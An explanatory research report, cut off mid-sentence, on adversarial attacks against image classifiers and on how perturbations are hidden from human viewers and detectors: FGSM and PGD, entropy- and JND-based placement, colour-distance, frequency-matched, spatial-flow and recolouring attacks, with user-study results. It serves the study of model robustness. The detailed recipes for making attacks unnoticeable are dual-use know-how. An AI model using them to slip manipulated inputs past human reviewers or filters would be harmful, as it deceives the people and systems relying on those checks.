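# Adversarial perturbations hidden from human inspection, and how far robustness measurements can be trusted

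## What is a hidden adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, such as a photograph, a recording or a sentence, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*, and the model under attack is the *victim model*. The perturbation is hidden if the person or program inspecting the input either doesn't notice it or sees nothing wrong with it. The attacker changes only the input to a finished model, unlike in data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns.

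People were deliberately evading classifiers well before the current interest in neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, cites 2004 work on spam filters with simple linear scoring rules. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered the same weakness in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar method that year. Szegedy's group took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label they had chosen. The changes were hard to see, and AlexNet labelled the altered photographs as ostriches, whatever they showed.

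This effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. On handwritten digits, the same group added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to 0%. An attacker can find a direction that causes errors with little computation.

### From a classifier to an attack

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value at one of 256 levels. Researchers often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels are 1/255 apart.

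A classifier is a function that takes such a list, x, and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to set the function's internal numbers, called its parameters, θ. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is when the correct label is y. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%.

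The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number increases. In training, the numbers are the model's parameters, and the training program adjusts them slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient so that the loss falls. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, and change the input slightly so that the loss rises. For the photograph above, this gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each value in the image.

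The nudge has to stay small, and most work measures its size with an ℓp norm, one of a family of measures of length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Shifting every value in the photograph by one level gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. Turning just two values from 0 to 1 gives the maximum ℓ∞ norm, 1, but a slightly smaller ℓ2 norm, 1.4. The *budget*, ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows, usually an ℓ∞ limit such as 8/255. This report later considers how well such limits match human perception. An *unrestricted attack* has no ℓp budget on the input and may recolour a whole object.

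With those pieces in place the simplest attack fits on one line. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each value can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the attack moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the full range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label of a photograph. That ε corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

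FGSM relies on a gradient computed at the starting point, and the gradient shifts as soon as the image does. The remedy is to take smaller steps and look again after each one. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits this repeated form to Kurakin and colleagues. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as projected gradient descent, or PGD, now a standard attack:

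xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips the change in each value to between −ε and ε. Suppose ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255. Four steps in the same direction change a value by the full 8/255. A fifth would bring the change to 10/255, and the projection reduces it to 8/255. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the value can move back toward its original level.

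PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, because the loss may have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that lay far apart but had nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

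### Why tiny changes suffice

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with one linear score, w·x: multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the choice that raises the score most is δ = ε·sign(w), and the score then rises by

w·δ = ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n,

where n is the number of input values and m the average size of a weight. The budget limits ε, but nothing limits n. Take the photograph with its 150,528 values, a mean weight size of 0.01, and ε = 1/255. The score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, although no value has changed by more than one grey level.

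If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of 5.9 against the correct answer takes a model from 95% confidence in that answer to 5%. With random noise of the same size, where each value goes up or down one level with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. An attacker can also shift the score less when the input is smaller. An MNIST digit has only 784 values, so with the same weights and the same ε the shift would be 0.03.

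For a linear model, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget increases the loss more than FGSM does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their parts behave almost linearly. That claim is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along the line from an image to its FGSM version. If the linear account were right, both ends would lie in a single region where the network is exactly linear. They did not, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed into new linear regions more often than lines in random directions. The sum above still shows that tiny changes can add up in any input with enough values, but it does not explain why they add up so reliably in deep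 networks.

### What the attacker knows, and what the score measures

Both attacks need the gradient, so they need access to the model itself. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the victim model, while a *black-box* attacker can only query it and see its outputs. Some black-box methods estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores, and others use only its predicted labels. Recent black-box methods succeed with fairly few queries, typically under 1,000 according to Vassilev and colleagues. In either setting, the attack may be targeted, aiming for one particular wrong label, or untargeted, aiming for any wrong label.

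A *transfer attack* avoids most queries to the target model. The attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed early on that this works, but unevenly. Digits altered to fool one small network every time caused a 20.3% error rate in a narrower network, while stronger random noise caused no errors there. Digits altered to fool the narrower network caused an error rate of only 6.6% in the first.

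The usual measure of resistance is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each is under attack within the budget. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack then makes it misclassify 36 of those, its robust accuracy is 54%. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its stated aim. If the attacker tries only the 90 images that the model had right, the success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%, so the two figures need not add up to 100%.

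*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust image models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the robust models had 82–94% accuracy on clean images and 27–64% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, clean accuracy was 50–84% and robust accuracy was 26–64% at a budget of 4/255. Both tests used AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of white-box and black-box attacks that *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for robust models, adopted as its standard test.

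Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. The same network scored 46% against their strongest white-box attack and over 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. A better attack might succeed on images where the one tested failed, so the measured figure is at best an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For that reason, *RobustBench* also invites *adaptive attacks*, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. A *certificate*, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated size changes the model's output.

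### Imperceptible, unsuspicious, valid

All of these numbers use the budget in place of a human observer, on the assumption that a small enough change is hidden. But "hidden" can mean at least two different things, and a third is often confused with them.

A perturbation is *imperceptible* if a person who sees both versions cannot tell them apart. It is *unsuspicious* if a person who sees only the changed version does not judge it altered. The changed input is *valid* if people would still give it the original label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made much the same distinctions between indistinguishable changes, inputs that arouse no suspicion and changes that preserve the content.

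The literature has not kept to those distinctions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example first as a natural-looking input and, a few sentences later, as one that seems identical to the original. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing altered images on people, does list keeping the label and not looking modified as separate requirements. But it calls the second requirement imperceptibility, even though its raters judge one image at a time rather than side by side with the original.

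The difference between an imperceptible change and an unsuspicious one is easiest to see in text, where almost any change is visible next to the original. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives a film review in which an attack changed "graced" to "gaced". Anyone comparing the two versions will notice the change, but someone reading only the second will probably take it for a typo and not suspect an attack.

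Genuine inputs can also look suspicious. Tonni and colleagues cite an unaltered review sentence that five out of ten readers attributed to a computer. In *SCOOTER*, raters who knew that some of the images had been modified gave untouched photographs an average score of only 0.6 to 1.0, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). If a photograph already looks retouched, it will still look suspicious after an imperceptible perturbation is added. A finding that people were suspicious of perturbed inputs therefore means little without the corresponding figure for unaltered ones.

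A change can also be valid without being imperceptible or unsuspicious. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past software that looks for copies. Cropping the picture or filming a television screen is obvious to every viewer, but viewers don't mind because they are still watching the same fight. Conversely, an unsuspicious change can be invalid. If a handwritten 3 is redrawn as a neat 8, nobody would suspect the result, but the old label no longer applies, and a model that classifies it as an 8 is correct. Only imperceptibility more or less guarantees validity, since a person who cannot tell two images apart has no grounds for labelling them differently.

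The property an attacker needs depends on who or what inspects the input. A person who can compare it with the original, such as a researcher with the original file, is the hardest human inspector to get past, but also the rarest in practice. Far more often, a person sees only one copy, such as a phishing email, and has no clean version to compare it with. The inspector can also be a *detector*, software that tries to flag adversarial examples so that a system can reject them. A detector can use signs that a person wouldn't see. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors caught nearly all AutoAttack images at the standard budget of 8/255. The boxing pirate only has to get past software, while the sender of a phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then a reader.

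## How can a perturbation be placed where the eye is least likely to notice it?

An ℓ∞ budget sets the same limit for every value in an image, but people notice changes more easily in some areas than in others. A change of ten grey levels can stand out in a clear sky and go unnoticed in gravel, so an attacker who needs a larger perturbation can put most of it in the gravel.

The placement of a perturbation matters more when the model under attack is robust. Against an ordinary classifier, a change of one or two grey levels is often enough, and it hardly matters where it goes. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* that more robust models force attackers to make larger changes, which leave visible patterns in smooth regions. The patterns vary with the model under attack, and people quickly learn to spot them after looking at a number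 of examples.

### Hiding changes in detailed regions

Göpfert and colleagues started from a targeted version of the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM. The method lowers J, the loss for a chosen wrong label y, step by step until the model assigns y with the desired certainty. Each step changes practically every value in the image by the same amount, ε (here a step size, not a budget), even in a blank background.

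The change that Göpfert and colleagues made is a *strength map*, E, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. For the pixel at position (i, j) and colour channel k, the update becomes

xᵢⱼₖ ← xᵢⱼₖ − ε · Eᵢⱼ · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))ᵢⱼₖ

A pixel with strength 0 does not change, and one with strength 1 changes by the full step. This can work because the output of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, depends more on how strongly a feature appears than on exactly where it appears.

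To show that an attack still works under such restrictions, they first used random, cloud-like maps on one photograph. With maps of average strength 0.43, 0.14 and 0.04, the attack needed 14, 17 and 86 steps, and each time the model labelled the result a slug with more than 99% certainty. The restrictions therefore require more computation and larger changes to the pixels that remain available. If those pixels are badly chosen, the result looks worse than that of an unrestricted attack.

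Göpfert and colleagues chose them by *local entropy*, a measure of how varied the grey values around a pixel are. They discarded colour, counted how often each grey level occurred in the pixel's neighbourhood, and turned the counts into proportions, p. The entropy is then

S = −Σ p log p

In a uniform patch, one level has p = 1, so the entropy is 0 because log 1 = 0. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2, and a patch that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit. For a given number of levels, entropy is highest when all are equally common, and it then equals the logarithm of that number. The maximum is 4 bits for sixteen levels, about 4.17 for eighteen and about 4.25 for nineteen.

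In general, the strength map is E = φ(S), where φ is a function that adjusts the map's brightness. For their experiment, Göpfert and colleagues used a cut-off at 4.2, so that the attack changed only pixels in high-entropy regions. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm or the size of the neighbourhood. To reach 4.2, a neighbourhood needs at least 19 grey levels if entropy is measured in bits, or 67 if it is calculated with natural logarithms. In either case, a clear sky will usually fall below the cut-off and foliage will often exceed it.

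Entropy is a rough measure of visual complexity because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. Smooth shading through 19 levels has the same entropy as those pixels shuffled at random, but a blemish would be easier to see in the shading. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledged that their method also left some artefacts, particularly around pronounced edges, though these were comparatively hard to see.

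### The user study

They then tested the method on 35 people. They drew 20 labels at random from the validation images of a standard ImageNet competition, and four photographs for each label, 80 in all. They attacked every photograph once with the basic iterative method and once with the entropy-based version. The victim model was Inception v3, the target label was fixed, and the required certainty was 0.99. Each step was 0.004, about one grey level, and an attack ran for at most 1,000 steps.

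Each participant saw 240 pairs of images in random order. The original appeared next to itself in 80 pairs, next to the basic attack's version in 80, and next to the entropy-based version in 80. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and the participant then clicked "Identical" or "Different", with no time limit on the answer.

People almost always recognised truly identical pairs as identical. On average, they judged fewer than half of the pairs with the basic attack to be identical, and more than half of those with the entropy-based attack. The difference between the two attacks was very large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between averages in standard deviations) of about 2.29, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. It was significant in two different tests, so there is little doubt that moving the perturbation into detailed regions made it harder to see.

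Göpfert and colleagues go further in their conclusion, describing the entropy-based images as "not perceived as differing from their respective originals". Their fifth hypothesis test contradicts this. They rejected the hypothesis that people would call the entropy-based pairs identical at least as often as the truly identical pairs, so participants did notice some of the changes. Still, a side-by-side comparison is a strict test of imperceptibility, even with only five seconds to look, and the method did well to pass it more often than not. Larger studies with human viewers come later in this report.

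The experiment also didn't address the problem that motivated it, because Inception v3 was an ordinary pretrained model with no defence. Göpfert and colleagues left testing their attack against defences to future work. A robust model would presumably require larger changes in the same regions, and the study can't show how large they could become before the texture stopped hiding them.

### Just noticeable differences

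A cut-off divides pixels into those the attack may change freely and those it may not touch. A graded limit would be closer to how people see. Engineers who compress images and video already use one, the *just noticeable difference* (JND), which is the smallest change a viewer can detect. They use it to decide how much information they can discard before anyone notices, and an attacker can use it to decide how large to make a perturbation.

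Part of the allowance depends on brightness. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, used the following threshold, where L is the luminance around the pixel on a scale from 0 to 255:

- T(L) = 17 · (1 − √(L/127)) + 3, if L is at most 127
- T(L) = 3 · (L − 127)/128 + 3, if L is above 127

The threshold is 20 levels on black, falls to a minimum of 3 at mid-grey, and rises to 6 on white. The usual budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels, which is below the threshold only where L is less than about 63, roughly the darkest quarter of the scale. On any brighter background without texture, the formula predicts that people could see a change of this size.

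Texture raises the allowance. A busy pattern makes it harder to see a weaker one laid over it, an effect known as *masking*. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, estimated texture masking, TM, from the strength of the edges around each pixel in four directions. They then combined it with the luminance threshold, LA:

JND = TM + LA − 0.3 · min(TM, LA)

The last term allows for overlap between the two effects. If brightness alone would hide a change of 3 levels and texture alone a change of 10, together they hide 12.1. Wang and colleagues scaled each pixel's step by its JND, so that the attack made its largest changes where the JND was highest.

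They also made a version that works on spatial frequencies, that is, how coarse or fine the patterns in an image are. It divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does, and describes each block as a mixture of patterns from coarse to fine. Each pattern has its own visibility threshold.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions as transfer attacks, which generally need larger perturbations than white-box ones. They computed the perturbations on Inception v3 and tried them on six other models, three of which had been adversarially trained. Ten volunteers saw 50 altered images per method, each beside its original for two seconds, and rated them from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible). The table gives the results for the strongest of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues adapted, with success rates averaged over the three models in each group.

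| Limit on the perturbation | Success, ordinary models | Success, adversarially trained models | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 14 levels | 66.9% | 32.1% | 2.15 |
| JND for each pixel | 66.5% | 34.1% | 3.15 |
| JND for each frequency | 55.2% | 45.8% | 3.58 |

The pixel version looked a full point better for about the same success. The frequency version looked better still, but success fell by about 12 points on ordinary models and rose by about 14 on adversarially trained ones. The improvement is "free", as the paper's title has it, only on average over six models, and an attacker facing an ordinary model would succeed less often. The gain on the adversarially trained models is still encouraging for attackers, since those are the defended models that Göpfert and colleagues left out.

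Neither version was imperceptible, since a rating of 3 meant acceptable distortion and 4 meant slight distortion. One reason is that the pixel version exceeded its own just-noticeable-difference (JND) thresholds. Wang and colleagues multiplied them by 2.2 to 2.35 to match the success of the uniform attacks. A pixel in a smooth area with a threshold of 3 levels could then change by about 7, which is half of what the uniform limit allowed but still enough that the eye should notice.

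The price also depends on the picture. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *AdvJND*, used a harsher rule that squares the JND values, rescales them so that the largest equals the budget, and cuts anything below half the budget to a quarter of its size. A pixel with half the maximum JND ends up with only a sixteenth of the budget. At a large budget of 0.2, or 51 grey levels, they compared the accuracy that models kept under the repeated form of FGSM, with and without this rule:

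- On FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing on plain backgrounds, accuracy was 5.7% under the ordinary attack and 16.6% under the JND version.
- On a selection of ImageNet photographs, the figures were 1.3% and 2.4%.
- On CIFAR-10, they were practically equal, at about 7.5%.

The attack weakened most on the clothing pictures because they have little texture to hide a perturbation in. The single-step attack FGSM weakened more. On the ImageNet photographs, it left the model with 43.6% accuracy, while its JND version left it with 58.5%. With extra steps, the attack recovered most of that loss and took 0.7 seconds per image on a 2017 graphics card. That was half the time of DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation and produced similar-looking images. Zhang and colleagues judged the images by eye and reported no test with other viewers.

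By contrast, Liu and colleagues set no cap on the perturbation and searched extensively. They rate a change as more visible if it is large relative to the luminance threshold, if the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels vary little, or if it is in a colour to which people are sensitive, with weights of 0.587 for green, 0.299 for red and 0.114 for blue. The attack is black-box and uses only the model's confidence. It evolves a population of 200 candidate single-pixel changes over 60 generations, then applies those that most reduce confidence in the correct answer relative to their visibility, until the label changes.

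The attack succeeded on all 1,000 images tested, but took about 38 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and 95 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Some of its CIFAR-10 examples changed just one pixel, in one case by 210 of the 255 levels, which any usual ℓ∞ budget would rule out. Sixty participants compared altered CIFAR-10 images with the originals and scored the difference from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). In all ten classes, this attack had a lower average score than two earlier ones that also change individual pixels. The comparison is narrow because it left out attacks that spread small changes over the whole image.

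### Distances between colours

Smooth regions have no texture to hide a perturbation, but colour can sometimes hide it. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, illustrated this with a small square of solid bright green. Random noise of up to 15 levels was visible when they added it to the green channel. The same noise wasn't visible in the blue channel, even though the two perturbations have identical ℓp norms.

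The norms miss this difference because equal steps in red, green and blue values don't correspond to equal steps in perceived colour. CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination, comes closer. It compares two colours by lightness (L′), chroma or colourfulness (C′), and hue (H′):

ΔE₀₀ = √( (ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + ΔR )

The divisors S come from large studies of human colour vision, and ΔR adjusts for the interaction of chroma and hue. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a difference below 1 is generally imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance.

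Zhao and colleagues replaced the ℓ2 norm with this distance. While the model still classifies the image correctly, their faster method changes the image to cause an error. Once the model misclassifies it, the method brings the image's colours closer to the original until the model classifies it correctly again, then repeats the process. After a fixed number of steps, it keeps the misclassified image with the smallest total colour difference from the original.

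The colour-based attack and DDN, an efficient attack that minimises the ℓ2 norm, were each run for 1,000 steps on 1,000 photographs against a white-box Inception v3. Both produced the chosen wrong label every time. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 17 levels for the colour-based attack and 7.6 for DDN, but the total colour difference was 57 for the colour-based attack and 112 for DDN. A test with a budget of 8/255 would therefore exclude a typical perturbation from the colour-based attack, although by total colour difference it is about half as visible as one from DDN.

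How much this matters to a viewer depends on the size of the perturbation. The total is an ℓ2 norm over all the pixels in a 299 by 299 photograph, so dividing it by 299 gives a typical difference per pixel. This is about 0.19 for the colour-based attack and 0.37 for DDN, both well below 1. Zhao and colleagues expected little visible difference between methods when perturbations are small. In a harder test, where the model had to prefer a wrong label by a wide margin, the typical differences rose to 0.39 and 0.80. The repeated form of FGSM reached 1.9. These figures average over about 89,000 pixels, so a perturbation with a low figure could still include a visible blotch in one corner.

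The smaller colour difference did not reduce white-box success. It did require more computation, mainly for the slower of the paper's two methods, which needs up to nine rounds of 1,000 steps to balance colour against misclassification, plus trial runs to find a starting point. The other, alternating method got most of the benefit in 100 steps. In transfer attacks, both colour-based methods roughly matched or slightly outperformed DDN, but did worse than repeated FGSM, whose changes are more visible. With the wide margin, 7.2% of the alternating method's images also fooled a second network, VGG-16, compared with 5.7% for DDN and 10.6% for repeated FGSM.

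A less computationally demanding option is to measure straight-line distance in CIELAB, a colour space in which such distances roughly follow perceived differences. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) used this distance and added a constraint that keeps perturbations out of smoothly textured regions. The extra computation was minimal, though CIELAB distance matches human judgement less closely than CIEDE2000 does.

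Colour can hide a perturbation in some places where texture can't, and vice versa. Texture-based methods work poorly on sky, ground and smooth artificial objects, but a colour-based perturbation can still be hidden there if the colour is strong. When Zhao and colleagues gave changes in textured areas less weight in the colour distance, the perturbation moved from smooth regions into detailed ones. No method they considered worked well in smooth regions with weak colour, such as a pale grey wall.

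The evidence that these images look better is weaker than the scores make it seem. Zhao and colleagues showed examples but ran no study with viewers, and they scored their attack by the same distance that it minimises, so it would score well whether or not its images looked better to people. Researchers still rely on automatic scores. *DASH* (2026), for instance, reports image quality with measures such as SSIM, which compares local structure, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. Dai (2026), in *Imperceptible adversarial attacks in images*, still describes how to define and evaluate imperceptibility as an open question.

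### Matching the image's frequencies

Another approach is to make the perturbation resemble the picture. Most of the contrast in photographs lies in broad light and dark areas (low spatial frequencies), with less in fine detail (high frequencies). *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* describes this pattern in THINGS, a database of more than 26,000 photographs. Gradient attacks on individual pixels don't follow the pattern, and people see the extra fine detail as grain. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) analysed perturbations on 100 images and found that such attacks kept a broader spread of high frequencies than an attack that works through an image generator.

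Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda of Doshisha University tried to remove this mismatch with a method called IFAP, published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. According to the university's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, converts it into frequencies, and reshapes it to fit an envelope derived from the image's spectrum. Earlier methods kept or removed the same frequency bands in every image, whereas IFAP can put more fine detail into a perturbation for a woven fabric than into one for a misty hillside.

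Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. They found that its images stayed closer to the originals in structure and texture than those of existing attacks. One of their measures is new and compares the spectrum of the noise with that of the image. IFAP controls that property, so a good score was expected. The perturbations also survived JPEG compression and blurring better, because noise that resembles the picture is hard to remove without damaging the picture. The university calls the attack "highly effective" but gives no success rates or running times, so it is unclear how much the constraint weakens or slows the attack. Matching the spectrum may also help the attack evade filters that detect unusual frequencies, which this report discusses later.

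It is less certain that a matched spectrum hides a perturbation from people. Photographs are strongest in low frequencies, so a matched perturbation will be too, and people may notice those frequencies. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns meant to fool a model on many images. It tested them in separate frequency bands, each limited by a JND threshold. Low-frequency perturbations showed up as false colours, for example on the ground, while middle and high frequencies produced textures that were harder to see. Using all bands together raised the fooling rate by about 10% over an earlier universal attack that was about equally visible.

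The two approaches therefore have different aims. JND limits are meant to keep each component too weak to see, while a matched spectrum makes a visible component look as if it belongs in the picture, which may be enough if the viewer never sees the original.

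## Can an image be changed a great deal and still look ordinary?

If the viewer never sees the original, the attacker doesn't have to keep the perturbation faint. A photograph would look just as ordinary if the car in it were a different colour or the photographer had stood slightly further to the left. Unrestricted attacks search among such alternatives for one that the model misclassifies. They don't limit the ℓp size of the pixel change, so they need another way to keep the picture plausible.

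Fazlija and colleagues count changed images as plausible if people rate them, on average, about as real as untouched images from the same collection. A slightly blurred result can therefore pass if the collection is made up of blurred old snapshots.

### Moving pixels

Take a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in which 14 white posts run from top to bottom in front of a dark hedge. Let every white value be 0.9 and every dark value 0.1, and move the whole picture one pixel to the right. Only the pixels at the edges of the posts change. There are 28 edges, each 224 pixels high with three colour values per pixel, so 28 × 224 × 3 = 18,816 values change by 0.8. The ℓ2 norm of the change is

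0.8 × √18,816 ≈ 110

Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 norm can't exceed about 12, even if all 150,528 values change by the full amount. The shift has an ℓ2 norm nine times that limit and an ℓ∞ norm more than 25 times the budget. The two photographs would still look the same side by side.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, based an attack called stAdv on this mismatch. It gives each pixel a small displacement, Δu horizontally and Δv vertically, and together these displacements form a *flow field*, f. The pixel at position (u, v) in the new image takes its value from position (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest ones. With a displacement of 0.3 pixels to the right, for example, the new value is 70% of the original pixel and 30% of its right-hand neighbour. The new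 colours are therefore always mixtures of colours from the original image, which avoids the speckled noise of pixel attacks.

The attack looks for the flow field that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term falls as the classifier comes to prefer the chosen wrong label. The second is the flow penalty, which τ weights (0.05 in the main experiments):

L_flow(f) = Σₚ Σ_q √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

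Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. The penalty depends on how differently neighbouring pixels move, not on how far they move. It is zero when the whole fence moves by one pixel, but it rises when a single pixel moves without its neighbours, which would tear the picture.

In practice, the flow is concentrated around the edges of objects. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow was on the bike, although the picture contained other objects. stAdv succeeded at least 98.8% of the time against undefended networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

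### Changing colours and textures

The simplest recolouring attack, from *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018), uses only two numbers. Fazlija's group calls it SemanticAdv. It describes each pixel by its hue (position on the colour wheel), saturation (colourfulness) and value (the highest of its red, green and blue levels), then adds one number to every pixel's hue and the other to every pixel's saturation, leaving the value unchanged. It needs no gradient and instead tries up to 1,000 random combinations, starting with hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation, until the label changes.

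The image stays recognisable because people name objects by shape more than by colour, and a uniform hue shift preserves shapes and adds no noise. Yet pixel values can change by the maximum possible amount, an ℓ∞ norm of 1, as when half a turn of the colour wheel takes pure red (1, 0, 0) to cyan (0, 1, 1). On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, an ordinary network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. For over 14% of the images, the first random hue was enough to cause an error.

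This method does not distinguish a car, which could be green, from a horse, which could not. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) addressed that problem with an attack called cAdv, which uses a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The network receives the lightness of each pixel, a few dots of colour as hints, and a mask that marks where the hints are. The attack keeps the lightness and the network fixed, and optimises the hints and the mask until the classifier gives the chosen wrong label. The colouring network has learned that colours are smooth within an object and change at its boundary, so the new colours usually follow this pattern. This safeguard failed when Bhattad's group optimised the network's weights instead. A grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a kind of fish.

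The attack also protects colours that people know well. The colouring network gives a probability for each possible colour at every pixel. The entropy of these probabilities is low for a road, which is nearly always grey, and high for an umbrella, which can be almost any colour. Bhattad and colleagues divide the image into eight colour clusters and start with 50 hints that carry the original colours, usually from the four clusters with the lowest entropy. Protecting more clusters makes the colours more realistic but weakens the attack. After JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded 52% of the time with one protected cluster and 38% with eight.

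Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, took their colours from real scenes. Their library holds 20 colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of thing, such as cars and mountains. A segmentation model works out which parts of the image show which kind. The attack draws a distribution for each part, combines them in proportion to area into one target palette, and recolours every pixel x by

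x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

where μ is the image's average colour, μ_H is the palette's, and T is a 3 by 3 matrix that gives the image the same spread of colours as the palette. The attack tries 50 random palettes, keeps the one that most misleads a substitute model, and then fine-tunes T, repeating the whole search ten times. There is a limit on the fine-tuning, but it applies to the nine entries of T and not to the pixels.

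Natural Color Fool applies the same matrix to every pixel, so a plausible palette for the whole scene doesn't guarantee a plausible colour for each object. That may be why Fazlija and colleagues found that it often gave the entire image a prominent tint.

Texture is harder to change without leaving traces. The second attack by Bhattad and colleagues, tAdv, takes texture from a photograph of the target class. It summarises texture with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features in a neural network occur together, regardless of their location. It then adjusts the victim image's pixels to bring its matrices closer to the photograph's, with a small term for the classifier's loss added to the objective. To keep the result plausible, the attack uses the target-class photograph whose features are closest to the victim image's and stops after one to three rounds of 14 steps, since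 a longer run can make a photograph look like a painting.

### Editing through an image generator

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Stable Diffusion, which is openly available, does this on a compressed representation of the image, called a *latent*, and a decoder then turns the latent into pixels. A small change to the latent can alter the grain of a wooden table or the outline of a leaf, and the decoded image will usually still look like a photograph.

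Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, give the clearest account of what this has to do with ℓp budgets. Their attack, AdvPP, treats an adversarial example x′ as a random draw from a product of two distributions:

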